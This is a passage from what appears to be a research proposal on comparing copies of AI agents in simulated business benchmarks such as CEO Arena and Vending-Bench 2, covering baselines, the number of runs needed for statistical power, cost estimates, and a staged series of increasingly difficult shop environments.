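All copies would need the same harness, including the same prompt, tools and memory. *CEO Arena* (2026) already does this for a different purpose. Its agents run competing companies for 500 simulated days, using the same three random seeds, and each agent has 24 results. The competitors include a fixed rule and a company that keeps its initial policies. A company that never changes its policies would be useful here too, because comparing a model with it shows whether the model has earned anything by acting.

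An experimenter also needs about 17 runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the typical spread between runs. Five runs of each can reliably detect only a difference about twice that large. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so 17 runs of each of three copies would cost about $5,300. That would be affordable, though training the copies would cost more.

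Small models might all go broke in a shop as difficult as Vending-Bench 2, which would make the comparison useless. Starting with an easier shop would avoid this, and making it harder in steps could show where any advantage disappears. In the first version, the experimenters would tell the agent the demand for every product and ask it to choose one week's stock, which is close to a choice test. They could then hide the demand, run the shop for a year and finally add dishonest suppliers, measuring the gap between the copies after each change.
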